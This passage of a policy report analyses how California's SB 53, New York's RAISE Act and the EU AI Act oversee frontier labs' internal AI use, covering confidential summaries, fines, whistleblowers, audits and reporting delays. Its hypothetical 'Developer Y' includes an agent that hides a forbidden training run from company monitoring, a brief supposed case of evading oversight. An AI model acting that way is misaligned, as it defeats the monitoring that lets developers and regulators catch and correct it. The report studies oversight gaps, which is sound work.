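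Industry groups objected even to the confidential version. In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and TechNet, a technology trade group, called quarterly reporting unnecessary. They warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the summaries. They also quoted the governor's expert working group on frontier AI, which had advised companies to take care when disclosing specific "details about concrete vulnerabilities".

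That advice only partly supports them. In the passage they quoted, the working group also wrote that companies could publish general details about risks without undermining security. A company could report that AI leads a quarter of its research tasks, which is a general detail, and leave out specific ones such as a hole in its monitoring. SB 53 already lets companies redact trade secrets and security details from their frameworks and transparency reports if they explain what kind of information they removed and why. The legislature could have applied the same rule to reports on internal use.

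The committee argued that the summaries matter because transparency reports cover only released models, while the most serious risks may emerge well before release. That is a good reason for the government to see the assessments, but it doesn't justify withholding them from the public.

A better argument for keeping the summaries secret is that companies may write more frankly for an official than for rivals and customers. But SB 53 doesn't specify what a summary must contain, so a company can send OES the same few reassuring sentences it would have published.

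Under SB 53, a company that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years. The law has no matching rule for the assessment behind a confidential summary, so an investigator who questioned a summary three years later might find that the company had discarded the records.

People outside the government also read published documents. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, said that OpenAI may have broken the law with its latest model releases. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, the group claimed that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for "loss of control", and hadn't done so. Right or wrong, the group could make this accusation because it could read the commitment and look for the assessments. It would have no way to notice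 that an internal-use summary was missing.

### New York and the EU

New York's law is also built around confidentiality, but it gives officials more choice about where a summary goes. Under section 1422 of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the DFS office may send internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, and it must consider sending them to the state's attorney general. The act doesn't define those entities or limit them to New York. The office could probably share a summary with a federal agency, or with California's attorney general, who could then compare it with the company's filings there. OES may not be able to share the summaries it receives with New York.

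The public can't use New York's freedom of information law to get a copy that the DFS office has sent to another agency. The exemption for copies that the office keeps is worded less precisely. It covers reports of internal-use assessments "pursuant to" section 1421, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422, so a journalist might argue that the exemption doesn't cover the summaries. The office could answer that the assessments come from the framework, which section 1421 requires, and that the act requires it to receive the summaries confidentially. A court would probably side with the office, because the legislature's intention is fairly clear.

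New York's annual report could be more informative than California's. From 1 January 2028, the DFS office must report to the governor and legislative leaders on incidents, recommended changes to the law, and "any information that the office deems relevant to frontier model safety". If five developers gave the office the share of their research tasks that AI leads, the law as it stands would allow it to report that the share had passed a quarter at three of them, without naming any. The office would have to leave out anything that compromised trade secrets or security, and with so few companies, readers might guess which ones it meant.

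In the EU, Model Reports go to the AI Office, and Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. Under Measure 10.2 of the EU code, signatories publish summarised versions of their safety frameworks and Model Reports only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

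A company could argue that the public doesn't need to know how its engineers use a model. It could then leave the subject out of the published summary, even though the full report has to describe it. The AI Office could disagree, but readers of the summary wouldn't know what the company had left out.

### Who would notice an incomplete summary?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, argues that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance. It expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. That seems right, and the problem is worse for internal-use summaries than for the rest of the law, because a journalist can test a public chatbot but can't watch a developer supervise its research agents.

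Both states excuse a false statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith. To overcome this exception, the attorney general would need to show what the company knew when it wrote the summary, or that no reasonable company would have written it. That evidence would be in internal messages, test results and logs, which the company doesn't have to send with the summary.

The fines are small for companies of this size. If a court treated each summary as a separate violation, four false summaries in a year could cost a company up to $4 million in California and $10 million in New York, where the maximum is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's original act set those limits at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so the same four summaries could have cost $100 million. California also cut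 its maximum from $10 million per violation to $1 million.

Industry groups told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that even a $1 million penalty was too much for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. Their concern about honest mistakes is reasonable, but $1 million is the maximum, and the amount depends on how serious the violation is. A company that filed a page late would have a strong case for paying far less.

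The November suit against OpenAI by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, shows that he will sue over what happens inside a laboratory. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the suit alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, so he can take legal action over internal use without relying on the reporting duties in SB 53. But he was responding to an attack that had already been in the news. If Developer X used AI to do a quarter of its research and nothing went wrong, he would have little reason to open an investigation.

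### What employees can report

Employees are the people most likely to know that a summary is incomplete, and SB 53 protects some of them. A company may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it a monthly update on what the company has done about the complaint.

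But covered employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and sees agents doing work that colleagues used to do probably isn't covered. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer if they told the authorities about a suspected violation of any law, including SB 53. Industry groups cited this older law as a reason not to write special rules for AI.

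The general law helps if Developer X's summary is false. It doesn't help much if the summary is true but leaves out the rise from 1% to 26%, because the company may not have broken any law. A covered employee could report that the rise itself was dangerous, but would need reasonable cause to believe that the danger was specific and substantial, and that it resulted from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who only thought the state should know would have no clear protection under either law.

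Staff may also lack some of the information they need to spot a false summary. SB 53 doesn't require a company to show its engineers what it sends to OES, so the engineers may know how much of the work AI does but not what the company has reported. The compliance officer who drafts the summary may not know that people have stopped reading most of the code.

Information is similarly split within the state government, because the summary goes to OES while the employee's report goes to the attorney general. But SB 53 lets the attorney general send employee reports to other state agencies, so an OES official could in principle compare the two. That would be one of the few ways the state could catch a misleading summary with its existing powers.

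New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection, according to Morrison Foerster. A version described in the California committee's 2025 analysis protected both employees and contractors, with fines of $10,000 for each violation. New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the state's Labor Law, still covers workers who report a suspected violation or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It would protect a worker who exposed a false summary, though one who exposed a true but uninformative summary would face the same difficulty as in California.

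### What OES can make of a summary

OES is a disaster agency that coordinates emergency response across California, distributes state and federal grants, and is replacing the state's 911 system. The governor's budget for 2026–27 gives it $3 billion and 1,914 positions, according to the Senate Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), and about a third of those positions are in grants and disaster funding. None of its nine divisions, which include the Seismic Safety Commission, is devoted to AI.

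OES oversees the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, whose web page hosts the link to the reporting portal. Cybersecurity specialists would be well placed to judge a report that someone had stolen a model's weights. They may be less able to tell whether a company's sabotage tests were hard enough, or whether reading a fifth of AI-led work is enough to catch a hidden fault. SB 53 doesn't require OES to hire people who can judge those questions.

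It doesn't explicitly require OES to read the summaries, either. OES must review the incident reports that developers send, but for internal-use summaries it only has to provide a way to submit them and keep them secure. New York copied this arrangement, so an official in either state might not break the law by leaving every summary unread.

An OES official who wanted to check a summary could compare it with what the company had published. If the company wrote in its summary that little had changed since the last quarter, but had reported on its blog that AI's share of research had risen from 1% to 26%, the official could ask for an explanation, though the company wouldn't have to give one. The comparison would also work best for companies that already disclose the most.

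The DFS office should find it easier to build expertise, because it has staff assigned to the act and a levy on developers covers its costs. SB 53 has no such levy. Even a skilled reader at the DFS office who noticed that Developer X's summary was suspiciously vague about human review would need access to the company's records to find out how much review took place.

### Stronger checks

The AI Office can ask for those records. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission may require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over its technical documentation and other information needed to assess compliance. If that information isn't enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluation can include access to source code. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from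 the Act's scientific panel.

A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Because the rule covers incomplete answers, a company can be fined for a truthful answer that leaves out part of what the Commission asked for.

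These powers extend to internal use if the Act covers the model. If Developer X sold a model in Europe and also used it for research, the AI Office could ask what share of research tasks the model led and who checked the results. If Developer X had never released the model, it could dispute whether the Act applied. The AI Office might follow up on a vague Model Report, but it would not know to ask about a model that no report mentions.

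California has considered requiring outside audits twice but has not adopted them. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to hire independent auditors and let the attorney general request unredacted records. An early version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. Anthropic supported the final bill as an example of "trust but verify", a phrase it took from the governor's working group. A legislative committee acknowledged in its analysis of the bill that the audits had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation.

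Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly independent audits, starting in 2028. If the auditors have to test whether a developer follows its own framework, the audits should cover internal use wherever the framework does. They could catch a company that had promised quarterly assessments and skipped two. They would be less useful if a company promised very little in its framework, because it could easily comply.

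Two California bills deal with who may act as an outside checker. As drafted in 2025, SB 813 proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers that volunteered, and AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors. A register could make auditors easier to trust, but neither draft would have required an audit of internal use, so another law would have to do that.

The federal government has relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An external auditor could examine how a company uses its own models, but the accord isn't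 legally enforceable, so a company that kept its auditor away from its research would face no penalty under the accord.

Evaluators embedded in the laboratories may provide the most direct check on internal use. Anthropic promised on 12 September 2026 to embed them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). An evaluator inside a laboratory can watch how research changes from week to week. Kwon and Casper describe a similar arrangement at American nuclear plants, where resident inspectors have access to live monitoring data. METR gathered a lot of evidence this way during its weeks inside Anthropic, far more than the public was allowed to read.

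Nuclear inspectors work for the government, however, while embedded evaluators would work at the company's invitation. Suppose an evaluator discovered that Developer X's July summary had left out the rise from 1% to 26%. SB 53 wouldn't require the evaluator to tell OES. It also wouldn't protect an evaluator who did, because legislators removed contractors from its whistleblower rules. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that this excludes third parties such as auditors.

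## How long would a jump in automation take to become known?

Officials can question a report only after they receive it. If a developer suddenly handed most of its research to AI, the two states would probably wait between one and four months for their summaries. The AI Office might hear sooner if the developer released the model. The public would have to rely on what the developer chose to publish.

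### A hypothetical: most routine research from 10 January 2027

Developer Y is a hypothetical large frontier developer that has an office in New York and has signed the EU code. On 10 January 2027 it gives a new model most of its routine research work, such as writing code for experiments, launching small runs and plotting the results. Six weeks later, on 21 February, it starts selling the model in the United States and Europe. It assesses the risk from internal use every quarter and sends California a summary on the last day of the quarter.

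On 1 February, one of its agents hides a forbidden training run from the company's monitoring. Staff discover this on 15 February and accept the same day that it is a critical safety incident.

The table shows how many days after 10 January each document would arrive. It is based on the narrow reading of EU law, under which a model reaches the market only when the company releases it.

| Document | Trigger | Arrives | Recipient | Can the public see it? | If the company never releases the model |
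|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised frontier AI framework | A material change to the written rules on 10 January | By 9 February (30 days) | Everyone | Yes, with redactions | Same |
| New York incident report | Staff identify the incident on 15 February | By 18 February (39 days) | DFS office | No | Same |
| Transparency report | Release | 21 February (42 days) | Everyone | Yes, but it need not mention internal use | None |
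| EU Model Report | Release | 21 February (42 days), or 12 March (61 days) after an interim report | AI Office | At most a summary | None on the narrow reading |
| California incident report | Staff discover the incident on 15 February | By 2 March (51 days) | OES | No | Same |
| California internal-use summary | End of the quarter | 31 March (80 days) | OES | No | Same |
| New York internal-use summary | End of the quarter | By 30 April (110 days) | DFS office | No | Same, if staff use the model in New York |
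| EU six-monthly update | Six months after release | 21 August (223 days) | AI Office | At most a summary | None for this model |
| States' annual reports | Fixed date | 1 January 2028 (356 days) | Governors and legislators | Probably | Same |

The Model Report is the first document that has to describe what the model did in the company's research. The company submits it when it releases the product, so the AI Office gets no warning beforehand.

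California's summary arrives 38 days after customers get the model, and even then it might not mention the change, because the California Legislature requires a summary only of the company's assessments. If Developer Y had finished its quarterly assessment on 5 January, the March summary could accurately describe a company where people still did most of the routine work. The next summary would arrive on 30 June, 171 days after the change. An extra assessment before the January rollout would prevent this delay, but the company might not regard the rollout as "extensive" enough to need one.

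The incident report is faster, although the agent's deception delays it by two weeks. It would show that something had gone wrong during internal use, but not that the model was now doing most of the routine research.

The six-monthly update matters more for changes that come after a release. If Developer Y had released the model in February but waited until 10 March to give it the research work, the first Model Report might have mentioned only a plan to do so. The next scheduled update would have been 164 days away, and the company could have skipped that update if the model itself hadn't changed.

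The annual reports are the slowest. California's Office of Emergency Services lists its first as due on 1 January 2027, nine days before the change, so the February incident could not appear until the second. New York's first report is due on the same day as California's second and isn't limited to incidents, so it could also mention the change in research.

The AI Office might have some idea before January of what was coming. Under the EU code, a company must estimate in its safety framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. The European Commission's text allows a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and requires the company to justify them. If Developer Y had made research automation one of its tiers, the AI Office could have had a forecast months earlier, though a forecast wouldn't show that the change had happened.

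### If the model never reaches customers

If Developer Y keeps the model to itself, there is no transparency report and, on the narrow reading, no Model Report. Unless there is an incident or the company changes its written rules, the first required document is the summary OES receives after 80 days, which it can't publish.

On Pistillo's wider reading of EU law, the developer would have to give the AI Office a Model Report on 10 January if European staff started using the model that day, though an interim report could push the full version back to about 29 January. The AI Office would then be the first authority to know. On the narrower reading, it may never receive a report on the model.

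It could still receive an update on the company's best public model. If that model had gone on sale on 1 November 2026, the update would be due on 1 May 2027, 111 days after the change, and it wouldn't have to name the internal model. Kwon and Casper expect that for purely internal models, European regulators will mostly have only the safety framework, which describes a company's procedures in general terms.

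This second version may become more common as automation advances. Delaney and colleagues think companies may hesitate to release models that greatly speed up AI research, because competitors could use them too. If so, developers would have the strongest reason to withhold the models that outsiders most need to know about.

### The arithmetic of periodic reports

A fixed schedule delays news by an amount that depends on when the change happens. If reports are due every *T* days and a change is equally likely on any date, then:

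average wait = *T* ÷ 2

longest wait = *T*

With a 91-day reporting cycle, a jump would take about 45 days on average to become known, and at most 91. If the company takes another 30 days to write and file the report, as New York's guidance allows, both figures rise by 30 days.

AI also improves between reports. Researchers often track its progress by the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*m* ÷ 4) between reports *m* months apart.

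| Reporting cycle | Average wait | Longest wait | Average and longest with 30 days for drafting | Growth in task length between reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 45 days | 91 days | 75 and 121 days | 1.7-fold |
| Six months | 91 days | 182 days | 121 and 212 days | 2.8-fold |
| One year | 182 days | 365 days | 212 and 395 days | 8-fold |

For example, if the best model could complete ten-hour tasks at the time of one report, the best model could complete 17-hour tasks by the next quarterly report, or 28-hour tasks by the next six-monthly one. An official who had judged a company's supervision adequate for ten-hour tasks would need to reassess it.

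The four-month figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which says task length has been doubling "roughly every four months". The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gives a similar figure of 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), based on the length of task that models complete 80% of the time.

Other estimates differ a good deal. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that task length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but every 196 days since 2019. At the faster rate, task length would grow 2.0-fold between quarterly reports and 4.1-fold between six-monthly ones. At the slower rate, it would grow 1.4-fold and 1.9-fold. METR later corrected its results, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. It also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks,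 so it is hard to tell whether the trend has continued.

A company's use of AI could change much faster than this trend, as it did at Developer Y on 10 January, or stay the same while the models improve.

### Six weeks with Mythos Preview

Developer Y's six weeks of internal use are realistic. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April. Delaney and colleagues give these dates and contrast them with the timelines of two OpenAI models. OpenAI used and tested GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. For GPT-5, Delaney and colleagues found evidence only of three weeks of testing by outsiders, but OpenAI may have used the model internally for longer.

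SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had filed a summary on 31 March, OES could have learned of the model a week before the public did. If it had filed on 30 April, the summary would have arrived 23 days after the public learned of the model. The filings are confidential, so outsiders don't know which date is closer to the actual one, or whether any summary mentioned the model.

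A quarterly summary can't be relied on to arrive before a release. If a company starts using a model on a random date and releases it 42 days later, the chance that a quarterly filing date falls in between is 42 ÷ 91, or 46%. If the company files 30 days after each quarter ends, the summary arrives in time only if a quarter ends within the first 12 days of internal use. The chance of that is 12 ÷ 91, or 13%. If a model is used only internally for six months, at least one summary should arrive before the release in either case.

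Anthropic's announcement included two facts that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required it to publish. Charnock and colleagues quote the company's statement that Mythos Preview was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", and they report its figure of an average fourfold gain in staff productivity.

Voluntary disclosure can also be faster than a quarterly report. Anthropic published its automation figure for August in September, and METR published its assessment of the company a week after finishing its work there. But when a company chooses the date, the public can also wait for months. AI's share of Anthropic's research had been rising since February, and Anthropic didn't publish its index until September.

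### Fixed schedules or triggers?

A duty to report whenever something important changes would shorten the wait. If the new model had undermined Developer Y's earlier case for safety, Delaney and colleagues' 14-day deadline would require an update by 24 January, 66 days before California's summary.

When reports depend on a trigger, the company has to notice the change and admit that it matters. For this reason, Charnock and colleagues think a fixed schedule is probably easier to enforce. If a company has agreed to report by 31 March, an official who has received nothing by then knows that a report is missing. With a trigger, silence could mean that nothing has changed, that the company has overlooked a change, or that it has decided not to mention one.

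A trigger also helps less when the change is gradual, like Developer X's rise from 1% to 26% over six months. If that rise was steady and the rule required a report after every increase of ten percentage points, Developer X would reach the first trigger after about 72 days. With 14 days to write it, the report would arrive on day 86, only five days before a quarterly one.

Such a rule should require the company to compare its current use of AI with what it described in its last report. If the company had to compare each change only with the previous day, it could increase its use by a percentage point a week and never have to report.

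Triggers also create more work. A company that made a significant change every month would have to write twelve reports a year instead of four, each within two weeks, and might rush them. Delaney and colleagues would keep the extra reports short by letting companies cover only what had changed and cite recent test results that were still valid. Small changes, such as giving a model one new tool, could wait for the quarterly report. If little had changed by then, that report could mostly repeat the earlier argument.

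Both proposals combine triggers with a quarterly deadline, which seems the best arrangement. Officials would learn of a sudden jump within weeks from a triggered update, and the quarterly report would cover slow changes and any that the company had failed to report earlier. The quarterly report should give the date of each important change so that officials can spot missed updates. They could then see, for example, that Developer Y handed over most of its routine research to AI on 10 January and should have sent an update by 24 January.

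Regulators could also limit the company's discretion by choosing triggers that leave records. The EU code already calls for lighter tests at set points, which companies can define by time, training compute, the number of people with access to a model, or the tools it can use. A regulator could require reports at these points as well as the tests. A step in the company's own approval process would also work as a trigger. Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test Mythos Preview for dangerous behaviour before giving staff wide access, according to Charnock and colleagues. A one-page notice at that stage would have taken little extra work and could have reached OES about six weeks before the announcement.

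Such a notice could even arrive before the research begins. If Developer Y had promised the same 14-day wait as Anthropic and notified officials when the wait started, officials would have known about the model on 27 December, two weeks before it took over the work.
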